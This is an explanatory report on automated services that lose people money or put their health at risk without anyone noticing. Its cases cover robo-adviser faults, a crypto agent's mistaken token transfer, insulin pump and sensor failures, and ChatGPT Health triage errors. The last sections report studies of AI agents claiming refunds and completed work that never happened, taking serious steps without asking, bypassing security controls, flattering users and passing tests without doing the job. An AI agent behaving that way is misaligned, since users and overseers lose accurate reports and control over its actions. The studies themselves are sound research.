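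The average *λ* across the ten services was 0.18, so subscribers made a real decision in fewer than one month in five. At that rate, someone who has permanently lost interest in a $15 service would make four or five more payments on average, about $68 in total, before canceling. *λ* ranged from 0.50 for one service to below 0.05 for another, which lost more than 30% of its subscribers when their cards changed.

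Inattention raised sellers' revenue by an average of 87% over what they would have earned from fully attentive subscribers. The increase ranged from 14% to more than 200% depending on the service. Einav and colleagues also tried a model in which subscribers notice the subscription every month but find canceling too much trouble. It fit the data nearly as well and gave an average gain of 120%. They suspect that inattention matters more, but call the evidence circumstantial.

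The difference would matter to someone choosing an AI agent. If Ruth has forgotten a subscription, an agent that only reads her accounts can help by listing it. If she knows about the subscription but dreads calling to cancel, she needs an agent that can cancel it for her.

The revenue figures are rough for two reasons. The models don't account for how automatic renewal affects who signs up, but in a newspaper experiment that Einav and colleagues cite, fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically, so some customers do anticipate the problem. About a fifth of the accounts that stopped paying for at least two months later resumed, and some of those people may never have meant to leave. Still, the error would have to be very large to make the effect unimportant. The researchers estimate that requiring subscribers to actively choose whether to renew every six months would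 remove 45% of the extra revenue from inattention.

### Faults inside robo-advisers

A forgotten subscription appears on a card statement, but customers of three large American robo-advisers had a problem that was harder to notice. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices investment firms, the software handled their money differently from how the companies had told them it would.

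Two of the cases concern tax-loss harvesting. If a fund that cost $1,000 falls to $900, the software sells it so the customer can deduct the $100 loss from other gains or income at tax time. It then buys a similar fund to keep the customer invested. If the customer buys the same or a nearly identical investment within 30 days of the sale, tax law calls it a wash sale, and the customer can't use the loss that year.

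Wealthfront told customers in a white paper that it monitored all their accounts "to avoid any transactions that might trigger a wash sale". It had never programmed its software to do this, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018). Wash sales could happen when the software rebalanced a portfolio or when the customer ordered a trade. At least 31% of the accounts using its tax-loss harvesting service had wash sales. These made up only about 2.3% of the losses Wealthfront harvested from 2014 to 2016, and a wash sale usually delays the tax benefit rather than eliminating it. To catch the problem, customers would have had to compare trade dates across all their accounts, which they thought the software was doing. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty.

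Betterment's software scanned every account for losses each trading day until January 2016. The company then split its customers into two groups and scanned them on alternate days, because it could trade only so much for everyone at once. The software could now miss a price dip that lasted one day. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023), the company did not analyze what this would cost customers or tell them about the change. For more than three years, some of its marketing still promised daily scans. Each time the software harvested a loss, Betterment also sent the customer an email saying that the service "works hard for you automatically, every day".

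A second problem affected customers who combined Betterment's own portfolio with one from another manager. The software skipped some harvests where the portfolios overlapped, to avoid wash sales between them. This was sensible, but Betterment had not told customers, and one of its notices suggested that harvesting would work as before.

Betterment also made two coding errors, which did more damage to fewer people. Because of these errors, it did not scan about 760 accounts whose owners had switched harvesting on. One error lasted nearly three years. The lack of harvest emails would not necessarily have alerted these customers, because customers whose investments have simply gone up get none either. For part of this period, Betterment had not kept accurate records of who had switched the service on, so it could not tell SEC staff when they asked.

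Betterment found both coding errors only after people outside the company asked questions. A client's question in June 2018 led it to one, and an investment adviser's question led it to the other in January 2019. The adviser had asked about the level of harvesting in its clients' accounts. It was in a better position than most customers to notice a problem because it could see several clients' accounts.

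Asking about a problem helped the people who asked more than anyone else. Betterment credited the adviser's clients with about $9,000 for the overlapping portfolios but gave nothing to other customers with the same problem. After the client's question, it fixed the error but did not notify the owners of the other affected accounts, because it had wrongly concluded that they had lost nothing. When it emailed customers about the nearly three-year error, it mentioned only missed opportunities in 2018.

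Betterment settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid $9 million, which the SEC set aside for affected customers. Betterment (2023) said the problems involved less than 1% of the losses it had ever harvested. ThinkAdvisor's *Betterment to Pay $9M SEC Fine for Tax Loss Harvesting Misstatements* (2023) quotes an expected median payout of less than $100 per customer.

These small numbers help explain why so few people noticed. The switch to alternate days cost about 25,000 customers $1.9 million over more than three years, or roughly $2 a month each, too little to justify an evening of checking. The coding errors cost the average affected account nearly $1,600, which was well worth finding, but only someone who knew how much harvesting to expect would have noticed that it was missing.

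The problem at Schwab was the design of its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, which kept part of each customer's money in cash. Schwab told customers it set the amount through a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology", and advertised no advisory fee and no hidden fees. But Schwab's own analyses showed that under most market conditions, customers would earn less with this much cash while taking the same risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). Schwab moved the cash to its affiliated bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid customers.

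A Schwab customer who checked their account would presumably have seen cash holdings that matched the company's description. They could not see the internal analysis or how the bank's profits had influenced the amount of cash. Schwab's subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. About $52 million was repaid profit and interest and $135 million was a penalty, so the total is not an estimate of what customers lost.

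| Fault | Period | Accounts affected | Estimated cost to customers | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront: no monitoring for wash sales | Oct 2012 to May 2016 | At least 31% of those using the service | No figure in the SEC's order | No explanation in the order |
| Schwab: cash that lowered returns | Mar 2015 to Nov 2018 | No figure in the SEC's release | No figure in the release | Schwab's own analysts knew |
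| Betterment: scans on alternate days | Jan 2016 to Apr 2019 | About 25,000 | $1.9 million | Betterment made the change itself |
| Betterment: skipped harvests in overlapping portfolios | Sept 2017 to Jan 2019 | At least 3,200 | $1 million | Betterment designed it; an outside adviser queried the results |
| Betterment: harvesting off because of coding errors | Nov 2015 to Jan 2019 | At least 700 | $1.1 million | A client and an outside adviser |

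### The agent that gave away its tokens

Robo-advisers follow fixed rules, so they tend to repeat the same mistake. An AI agent can also make an unusual mistake once. The best-known financial example so far happened in February 2026. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built an agent called Lobstar Wilde and given it about $50,000 in cryptocurrency, an account on X, and the ability to trade and send money without asking him. Pash, posting as pashpashpash, gave the fullest account in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*.

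Soon after the launch, strangers created a cryptocurrency token named after the agent and put 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens, into its wallet. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of these tokens and sending them, with a mocking reply, to people who begged for money on X.

One morning, Pash found that the agent had been inactive for more than six hours. It had tried to use a tool with a name longer than 200 characters, and the language model's provider was now rejecting every request that included the faulty message. Pash couldn't repair the conversation, so he started a new one. The agent still had its files, including a description of its personality, but it had never recorded the 52 million tokens in them. It had learned about the tokens in the old conversation, which was no longer in its working memory.

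Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old messages. It resumed its old habits, including giving to beggars, but didn't learn that it already owned a fortune in tokens. Then a stranger asked for 4 SOL (about $320 in cryptocurrency) to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 of its token. It checked the balance only after the purchase, mistook all 52 million tokens for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

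Accounts of the loss vary. Pash put it at about $450,000, and SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* at $441,000. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) gives the agent's own figure of about $250,000. The stranger sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes and reportedly got around $40,000. Selling 5% of the supply of such a thinly traded token at once drives the price down, so Pash could not have quickly withdrawn the higher amounts.

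In Pash's account, the agent understood the request well enough but was wrong about its own balance. This conflicts with Finder's description of the case as an agent misreading a plain-language instruction. Comparing the balance before and after the purchase would have helped, but clearer instructions would not.

Pash noticed the crash, restarted the agent, and concluded that it was working again because its personality had come back within minutes. He didn't check the wallet. He learned about the transfer when people on X started tagging him, and at first he suspected somebody had attacked the agent. He admits he already knew what an agent loses in a restart.

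The gift also did surprisingly little damage to the agent's results. The attention led to more trading in the token, and the agent's wallet earned a fee on each trade. Within days the wallet held more than $300,000, six times its starting balance. The agent made this money after one of the worst mistakes an agent could make, which is one reason returns are a poor test of an agent.

Few people will give an agent this much freedom, and Pash was running a public experiment, partly for fun. But the same kind of failure could easily happen elsewhere. If Ruth's agent restarted on payday and still had her standing instruction but no record of having moved the $140, it could move another $140.

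### Since the brokers opened their doors

Robinhood began letting customers connect their own agents in May 2026. Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull also introduced trading agents during the year, according to Finder. Yet when Finder looked in August at who pays for an agent's mistakes, its opening example was still Lobstar Wilde, which had no brokerage account. This is weak evidence that few losses among ordinary customers had become public by then, and much weaker evidence of how many had occurred.

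Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, reports that a coalition of global banks fears AI shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. The banks may well be right, but they were describing what could happen, and they have a commercial interest in how people pay.

The short list of public losses doesn't show that trading agents are safe, because problems can take years to become public. Wealthfront's false claim dated from October 2012, and the SEC's order came in December 2018, more than six years later. For Schwab and Betterment, the gap was more than seven years. If trading agents follow the same pattern, a fault that began in May 2026 might not become public until the early 2030s. Customers who don't check their trades don't complain about bad ones, and those who do notice one have little to gain by reporting it, since all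 five platforms put the risk of a bad trade on the customer.

It is also hard to say whether these agents trade well. The figures Robinhood published in September cover accounts and tool uses, not gains and losses. A useful test would last long enough to include a falling market and compare returns after trading costs with those from holding an index fund. It would also run the same model many times, because one agent's good month might be luck. Pash's wallet meets none of these conditions. It grew for a few days, mostly on fees from other people's trades.

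### Four ways to lose money without noticing

A **single large error** is one action that costs a lot, such as transferring 52 million tokens. People usually find out about these errors, but often too late to do anything. The stranger sold the tokens within about fifteen minutes, so even an owner who checked the wallet every hour would probably have been too late to stop the sale. For Ruth, the equivalent might be an agent that sends her whole rent to the wrong account.

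With a **small repeated leak**, by contrast, each loss is too small to notice, and the total depends on how long the leak continues. Betterment's alternate-day scans are the clearest example, and Wealthfront's wash sales were another. A leak can also come from trades that never happen. The customers whose tax-loss harvesting was off lost money this way and had no transaction to question. Such a leak is hard to find by reading an agent's messages, because an agent that reports its actions may have nothing to report.

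**Drift from the user's goal** happens when the software keeps doing something the person no longer wants. For example, someone may keep paying for a subscription they no longer want because they have forgotten about it. Ruth told her agent to move everything above $800 into savings. If her rent goes up by $100, the agent will still follow her instruction and leave her short. Sexton's customers may have used more electricity than they would have if they had seen the bill, even though every payment was correct.

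An agent can also drift from its goal by itself, although it may be hard to tell whether it has. According to SolanaFloor, Pash launched Lobstar Wilde to turn $50,000 into $1 million. By that goal, the agent was already drifting when it gave money to strangers, long before the big mistake. But Pash writes that he told the agent to be itself and have fun, in which case the gifts were more or less what he had asked for. Without a clear record of the goal, an owner has nothing to measure drift against.

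The last kind is a **conflict of interest**, in which the provider profits from a result that is worse for the customer. Schwab's cash allocations were deliberate, and better software would have carried out the same policy more efficiently. Subscription sellers have a milder conflict, since they earn more when customers forget, whether or not they try to make customers forget. Checking transactions for errors is unlikely to reveal a conflict, because there may be no errors. The customer would need to know what a provider without the conflict would have done. If the maker of Ruth's shopping agent earned a commission from certain shops, the agent could find her a blood-pressure cuff for $58, under her limit and as described, when an equally good one was on sale elsewhere for $40.

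## What goes wrong when nobody reviews automated health monitoring?

If Ruth ignores her savings account for six months, she can still check the bank statements later. Blood sugar leaves no comparable record. A laboratory test can show someone's average level over the past two or three months, but the level at 3 a.m. on a particular night has to be measured at the time. If a worn sensor was wrong that night, its stored history is wrong too, and it is too late to check it with a finger-prick test. Health errors can also cause harm within hours, whereas Betterment's alternate-day scans cost customers about $2 a month.

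### How an insulin pump uses its sensor

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to take it as a drug. Too much insulin causes hypoglycemia, or low blood sugar, which can lead to seizures, unconsciousness and death. Too little lets blood sugar rise, and going without insulin for long enough can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The usual target range for blood sugar is 70 to 180 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL).

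Automated insulin delivery takes over much of this balancing. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021) describes how one widely used system, made by the American company Tandem, works. The algorithm predicts the glucose level 30 minutes ahead from the sensor's readings and the insulin already delivered, and the pump adjusts the dose accordingly.

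| Predicted level in 30 minutes | What the pump does |
|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Stops background insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces background insulin |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps to the usual background rate |
| Above 160 | Increases background insulin |
| Above 180 | Can also give an extra dose, at most once an hour |

For the extra dose, the algorithm calculates how much insulin would bring the level down to 110, and the pump gives 60% of that. Then a new reading arrives and the process starts again. (The targets are different when the wearer turns on the sleep or exercise setting.)

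The loop corrects many dosing errors. If a dose is slightly too large, the next few readings fall and the pump cuts back. But every step depends on the sensor, so the loop can't correct an error in the readings.

### False highs and false lows

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a wearer's blood sugar by 50 mg/dL. The true level is steady at 100, but the sensor reads 200. The algorithm predicts that the level will still be 200 in half an hour and calculates that 1.8 units would bring it down to 110. The pump delivers 60% of this, or 1.08 units, which lowers the true level by 54, to a dangerously low 46 mg/dL. The sensor, still 100 too high, now reads 146, so no low-sugar alarm sounds. Anyone who looks at the app will see a high reading that the pump appears to have fixed.

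This calculation is simplified because the real algorithm also allows for insulin still working from earlier doses, but errors of this size do occur. *Interference of Intravenous Acetaminophen with Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (Matsuyama, Meiri and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-year-old boy with an automated pump who was given acetaminophen, a common painkiller, through a drip after an appendix operation. The drug interferes with the chemistry of some sensors. An hour after the first dose, his sensor read 171 mg/dL while a blood test read 95. Matsuyama and colleagues estimate that the error peaked about half an hour after each dose, when the sensor read 55 to 114 mg/dL too high. The error tended to be larger when his true glucose level was lower, which is when extra insulin would do the most harm.

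The boy came to no harm because the hospital staff knew about the interference. They switched off the automatic dosing each time they gave the drug and tested his blood at the bedside. Tablets seem to interfere much less, at least with some newer sensors. Matsuyama and colleagues cite a study in which a one-gram tablet dose shifted readings on one such sensor by about 3 mg/dL on average.

A falsely low reading has the opposite effect. Altnickel (2026), in *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, describes two weeks of a ten-year-old boy's treatment with an automated insulin pump. Pressure on his sensor sometimes lowered the reading, and the pump responded by reducing or stopping his insulin. His blood sugar then rose, often so far that his caregivers had to give extra insulin by hand. They did this 18 times in the 14 days. Afterwards they usually kept watch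 for another 90 to 120 minutes, because the pump had resumed dosing and the combined insulin might lower his blood sugar too far.

The boy's caregivers had to intervene on 12 of the 14 nights, for an hour or two at a time. Altnickel reports that his blood sugar was more stable overall, but that they lost sleep and grew less sensitive to the alarms. So close monitoring can wear people down even when it works. The report covers one child over a selected fortnight, with no comparable record from before he had the pump. He wore a FreeStyle Libre 3, a model whose maker recalled some sensors in November 2025 for false low readings. Altnickel doesn't mention the recall, but a faulty sensor might explain some of the lows.

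### Recalls and missed alerts

Abbott made the recalled sensors, and about 3 million were affected, according to HealthDay, a health news service. *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, a notice from the US Food and Drug Administration, says the false low readings could harm people by leading them to eat more carbohydrate than they needed, or to skip or delay an insulin dose. By 7 January 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault. When HealthDay published its report, about 60 of the injuries counted so far, and none of the deaths, had occurred in the United States.

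According to the FDA, the danger comes from decisions people make after looking at the sensor. Checking the app more often would only have shown them the wrong number again. They needed a fingerstick test, which they could do with the meter built into Abbott's separate reader. But these sensors are meant to replace routine fingersticks, so a wearer needs a reason to doubt the reading before doing one. The FDA suggests testing when readings don't match symptoms or expectations. That will catch a bad error in someone who can feel high or low blood sugar, but not everyone can.

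Abbott had recalled three lots of the same sensor in 2024 for the opposite fault, falsely high readings. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* lists two injuries and no deaths from that fault. A false high is arguably more dangerous for someone taking insulin, so the toll was probably smaller because few sensors were faulty.

Other failures left the sensor's readings intact. Tandem's phone app lets people view their insulin pump's data and control some of its functions. Version 2.7 for the iPhone, released in February 2024, could crash, restart and crash again, according to FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*. The repeated restarts caused heavy Bluetooth traffic, which drained the pump's battery and could shut the pump down early, stopping insulin delivery. Tandem told customers in March to install an update, but in August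 it warned that some pumps were still losing power after the update, and released another. Users who stopped checking the battery after the March update could therefore still have gone without insulin.

Many wearers rely on a phone alarm to wake them if something goes wrong. FDA (2025) warned that these alarms sometimes failed to sound, or sounded too quietly to hear. The causes were ordinary changes to a phone, such as turning on "do not disturb", connecting wireless earphones or updating the operating system. The American Hospital Association (2025) relayed the FDA's statement that some of the reported cases may have contributed to serious harm, including death. Without testing the alarm, a wearer can't tell whether silence means that nothing is wrong or that the alarm has failed. The FDA recommends checking the alert settings at least once a month.

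False alarms account for the most injuries. According to Newsroom America (2026), which relayed an FDA notice in November, some Tandem Mobi pumps falsely detected blockages in the insulin flow and stopped delivering insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted the pump. An awake user could do this quickly, but one who slept through the alarm would go without insulin.

| Fault | Injuries and deaths reported | What the user could have noticed |
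|---|---|---|
| FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors reading too low (2025) | 860 serious injuries, 7 deaths | Symptoms that did not fit the reading |
| FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors reading too high (2024) | 2 injuries, no deaths | Symptoms that did not fit the reading |
| Tandem app draining pump batteries (2024) | 224 injuries, no deaths | A battery running down faster than usual |
| Missed smartphone alerts (2025 warning) | No counts; deaths possible | Nothing, without testing the alerts |
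| Tandem Mobi false blockage alarms (2026) | 1,248 serious injuries, no deaths | The alarm, and insulin delivery that had stopped |

These counts can't be compared as accident rates because the products have different numbers of users. They also depend on people reporting injuries, and a report doesn't prove that the fault caused the injury. The notices don't include the number of people who spotted a fault in time, so we can't tell from them how much checking helped.

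In another case, the dosing software was at fault. When a sensor lost its connection and blood sugar was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap, Tandem's software filled in the missing trend incorrectly and could deliver too much or too little insulin. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) covers only 85 pumps, and Tandem phoned the customers the day after it began the recall. Phoning customers was possible with so few pumps but would be much harder with 3 million sensors.

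### Better control on average

Despite these failures, there is strong evidence that automated insulin delivery improves blood sugar control. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* (Steiman de Visser, Waraich and colleagues, 2025) combined 11 randomized trials with 901 young people in total. Those using automated systems spent 11.5 percentage points more time in the target blood sugar range than those on other treatment, nearly three extra hours a day. The gain was 19.7 points at night and 8.5 during the day.

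The systems therefore helped most while families were likely to be asleep. This makes sense because the overnight alternative to an unsupervised pump is usually a fixed dose or adjustments by a tired parent.

Time in range is calculated from glucose sensor readings, so if the sensor is wrong, the pump will give the wrong dose and the score may still look good. But the trials also measured HbA1c, a laboratory test of average blood sugar that doesn't depend on the sensor. HbA1c fell by 0.41 percentage points more with automated systems. That is slightly less than the 0.5 points Steiman de Visser and colleagues had set as a clinically meaningful change, but it is good evidence that the improvement was real.

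Adults with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies still make some insulin but respond to it poorly, also benefit from automated insulin delivery. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 786 participants and found a gain of 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day.

The results for ketoacidosis are less reassuring. In the six trials of young people that reported it, seven cases occurred with automated systems and one with other treatment. Part of the difference is because more participants had automated systems, but Steiman de Visser and colleagues still estimate that the rate was about 2.2 times as high with them. The plausible range is 1.1 to 4.4, and eight cases are too few to establish that automated systems increase the risk. Still, the estimate is hard to square with their summary, in which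 they describe the benefits as coming without more adverse events.

*Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a 2026 review, attributes the ketoacidosis in the trials it covers to people not using the device as directed or to failures of the infusion set, the tube and needle that carry insulin under the skin. On this account, the algorithm wasn't to blame. But if the needle slips out, the pump can log a dose that never reaches the body. The log is then wrong in the same way as the message from Ruth's agent about a transfer that failed. The wearer would have to look at the needle site or test their blood to find out.

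Trial participants get more attention than most patients, so results from everyday use matter too. Breton and Kovatchev analyzed 9,010 people who used Control-IQ for a year. The typical user's time in range rose from 63.6% to 73.6% within two weeks and stayed there, with the automation running 94% of the time. If people had become dangerously careless as they got used to the system, we would expect time in range to fall somewhat over the year.

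However, the analysis included only people with 12 months of data, which leaves out anyone who gave up sooner. Breton and Kovatchev cite a study of an earlier system, in which 30% of 92 children and young adults had stopped using the automation within six months. Their own analysis also had no comparison group and no record of how often users checked anything. Both work at the University of Virginia, which developed the algorithm.

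### When no alert means very little

Unlike a serious insulin failure, which usually makes people feel ill, high blood pressure often causes no symptoms for years, so someone who gets no warning may never think to check. Since September 2025, some Apple Watches have been able to alert their owners to possible hypertension (high blood pressure). According to Apple's *Hypertension Notifications Validation Paper* (2025), the watch uses an optical sensor to track changes in blood volume under the skin, and software analyzes the data in 30-day periods. The watch doesn't measure blood pressure, and it alerts the user only if the software finds signs of hypertension.

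Two numbers describe how well such an alert works. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who get an alert, and specificity is the share of people without it who don't. Apple compared the watch with home blood pressure monitors in a study of more than 2,000 people. The sensitivity was 41.2% and the specificity 92.3%, according to both epocrates' *Smartwatch hypertension alerts show promise but miss many cases* (2026) and AAFP's *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians. (The AAFP gives the underlying count as 214 of 585, which would be 36.6%. It probably transposed two digits, since 241 of 585 is 41.2%.)

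An example with 1,000 users, 30% of whom have hypertension without knowing it, shows what this means for someone who gets no alert. With sensitivity rounded to 41% and specificity to 92%, the users divide as follows.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 123 | 177 | 300 |
| No hypertension | 56 | 644 | 700 |
| Total | 179 | 821 | 1,000 |

Of the 821 people who get no alert, 177, or about 22%, have hypertension. Each user had a 30% chance of having hypertension before putting on the watch, so a month without an alert lowers that chance by only about eight percentage points.

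The share of users without an alert who have hypertension depends on how common the condition is in the group. That share is about 7% if 10% of the whole group has hypertension, and 39% if 50% does. The absence of an alert is therefore least reassuring for the people most at risk, who include many older users.

Wearing the watch for longer may help less than people expect, because the software may keep missing the same people, for instance if something about their circulation makes the signs hard to detect. Six months would catch about 96% of cases if each month gave an independent 41% chance of detection, but fewer if the software repeatedly missed the same people. One 30-day study can't show how often that happens.

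An alert can also be wrong. In the example, 56 of the 179 people who get an alert (about 31%) don't have hypertension. If only 10% of users have hypertension, nearly two-thirds of alerts are false. The alert comes with advice to measure blood pressure at home for seven days and talk to a doctor. This is a cheap and sensible way to check whether the alert is right, although some people will worry during that week.

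Ruth already takes a tablet for high blood pressure, so Apple doesn't intend the feature for her, and she can't conclude from a lack of alerts that the tablet is working. Her agent's daily message doesn't help either, because the agent checks only her pulse and sleep. She might easily read "nothing unusual overnight" as being about her health in general, even though the blood pressure cuff she bought is still in its box.

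### ChatGPT's advice on emergencies

Unlike an alert, a language-model assistant interprets information and recommends what to do. Soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether it could judge how urgently a person needed care. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, from Mount Sinai, where they work, calls their *Nature Medicine* study the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

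ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. It did well on the two middle levels, urgent and semi-urgent. Researchers tested it on 60 patient scenarios written by clinicians, each presented under 16 different conditions, for a total of 960 responses. Three physicians independently decided how urgent each case was.

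Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that the tool handled strokes and severe allergic reactions well but missed emergencies whose danger was less obvious. For diabetic ketoacidosis, which a stopped insulin pump can cause, it sometimes recommended an appointment within 24 to 48 hours. Someone whose pump had failed overnight could have asked ChatGPT about their nausea in the morning and concluded that it could wait.

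In some cases, the answer contained the correct information. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a case in which a patient had signs of early respiratory failure, and ChatGPT Health described the danger in its explanation but then advised the patient to wait. A user who read only the recommendation would not have seen the contradiction.

Playing down the symptoms also made ChatGPT much more likely to recommend less urgent care. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives an odds ratio of 11.7 for this shift. If ChatGPT would otherwise recommend less urgent care in 10% of cases, for example, that ratio would raise the share to about 57%. People often play down their own symptoms, especially if they are busy or afraid of the bill, so this weakness could matter a good deal.

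The study is a limited guide to what users face now. The 960 responses came from variations of only 60 scenarios, so the emergency figure is based on a small number of distinct cases. The study scored ChatGPT against physicians' judgments, so it can't show whether ChatGPT did better or worse than a nurse on the phone or a worried person deciding alone. OpenAI also relaunched the service in July 2026, so the January version's error rates may not apply to the current one.

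### The cost of checking every day

Missed emergencies are the more serious error, but needless recommendations to see a doctor could be much more common. If ChatGPT Health at launch had received 100 non-urgent questions for every emergency, then at the study's error rates it would have sent about 125 people to unnecessarily urgent care for each emergency it underrated. Some would have lost an afternoon, and others might have had tests and treatment they didn't need.

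False alarms add up faster when software checks without being asked. Ruth's agent looks at two measures every morning, which makes 730 checks a year. If each check has a 1% chance of flagging something harmless, she will get about seven false alarms a year. At 8%, which is the Apple Watch feature's false alarm rate over a whole month, she will get about 58, or more than one a week. The first few could make her anxious, but by the thirtieth she would probably swipe the alarm away without reading it.

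Making the agent less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more real problems, and Ruth would notice only that it had become less annoying. False readings can also lead people to take harmful precautions. *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems*, a 2026 review, notes that someone with normal blood sugar may eat carbohydrates they don't need because a falsely low reading frightened them.

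The triage study began with a patient who had already decided to ask for help, so it doesn't show how well an assistant would notice a problem by itself. To test that, researchers could give the assistant months of real watch data and medical records, one day at a time, from a mix of people who later fell ill and people who stayed well. They would record how many days the assistant took to raise each problem and how many messages it sent to the healthy people.

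## Why do an agent's errors escape users who do look?

People who check an agent's work can still miss its errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people who knew at least basic Python complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied tests did not catch. The researchers had warned everyone that these tests covered only basic functionality. Participants failed to fix the mistake in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

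Many participants who missed the mistake had checked the agent's work. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. Those who fixed the mistake spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, against 5.8 for those who did not, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. An obvious failure made people more attentive, but only briefly. The numbers are small, but participants caught 12 of 24 mistakes when the flawed task came straight after one in which the tests had failed, and only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

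### What users complain about

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts that 82,951 people had written on eight Reddit forums about AI between January 2025 and June 2026. They wanted to list the kinds of delegation failure, in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user did not expect. An agent that falsely claims to have solved a coding problem counts, but one that is only unable to solve it doesn't.

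One researcher read posts from each forum until 15 of them described such a failure, and the team sorted the resulting 120 posts into categories. A language model then searched larger and larger samples for failures that fit none of the categories. This added six categories, for a total of 23, which the team arranged in seven groups and named MANDATE. A language model then labeled the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts, less than 3% of all posts. When two of the researchers labeled 95 posts by hand, they found that about 95% of the model's labels were correct but that it had missed about a third of the failures.

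| Group | Share of failures found | What the agent does, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | Runs on without making progress |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | Ignores an instruction or departs from an agreed plan |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | Reports work it never did |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | Takes a serious step without asking |
| Social norm violation | 6.8% | Flatters the user or sounds too certain |
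| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Reveals private data |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | Passes a test without doing the job |

The shares describe what people post about. Almost anyone will complain about an agent that repeats the same steps for an hour and uses up a paid allowance, but people will complain about a file the agent skipped without telling them only if somebody finds out.

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. Each person read short scenarios showing five of the 23 failures and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. People tended to rate the more severe failures as harder to notice, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between severity and ease of noticing (−1 would mean that the two orderings were exact opposites). Bypassing a security control, taking a serious step without asking and misreporting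 completed work were all among the failures rated more severe and harder to notice.

Participants had also experienced the noticeable failures more often. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery, 13 had experienced it, compared with 5 of the 17 who rated bypassed security controls. Agents may seldom bypass controls, but people also can't report a failure they never discovered. They also forget failures they did discover. When the survey began by asking for an example from memory, only 36 of the 73 participants described a real delegation failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds. After they had read the scenarios, every kind was familiar to at least one of them. A user who checks an agent's work without a reminder of what can go wrong will probably think of only a few kinds of failure to look for.

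The survey measured how noticeable participants thought the failures were, not whether they would have caught them. Some may have rated a failure as serious because it was hard to notice, which would make part of the correlation an artifact of the questions. Between 14 and 17 people rated each kind of failure. Those who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than those who only imagined it. Most of the posts came from programmers who chose to write them, and 45% of the survey participants worked in software engineering. I don't expect the percentages to carry over to agents that handle money or monitor health, but the kinds of failure are more likely to.

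A second list covers a wider range of everyday life. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of breakdown between people and agents. In 152 incidents, nobody noticed an error until it had affected later actions or other people. All 12 kinds occurred both when the user was involved in every contribution and when the agent took the lead. Wang and colleagues conclude that giving an agent less freedom changes the form of failures but does not rule them out. Less freedom may still make failures rarer, but a collection of publicized incidents can't show whether it does.

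### False reports of completion

The most direct reason users miss an error is that the agent tells them it succeeded. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs in which agents served simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, and compared the agents' closing messages with the companies' databases. In one airline case, the agent told the customer that it had refunded $686 to their card, but the database contained no refund. Agents claimed success in 45% of the airline tasks they failed and 47% of the retail tasks they failed.

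Agents succeeded in 4,538 of the airline and retail runs and falsely claimed success in about 600. If they also announced every real success, about 12% of the "done" messages customers received were false. The models date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones presumably fail less often.

Only 3% of the failures in the telecoms tasks came with a false claim. In those tasks the simulated customer could verify the result independently, which Advani thinks may have kept the agents' reports honest. But this was only one set of tasks, and it differed from the others in other ways too.

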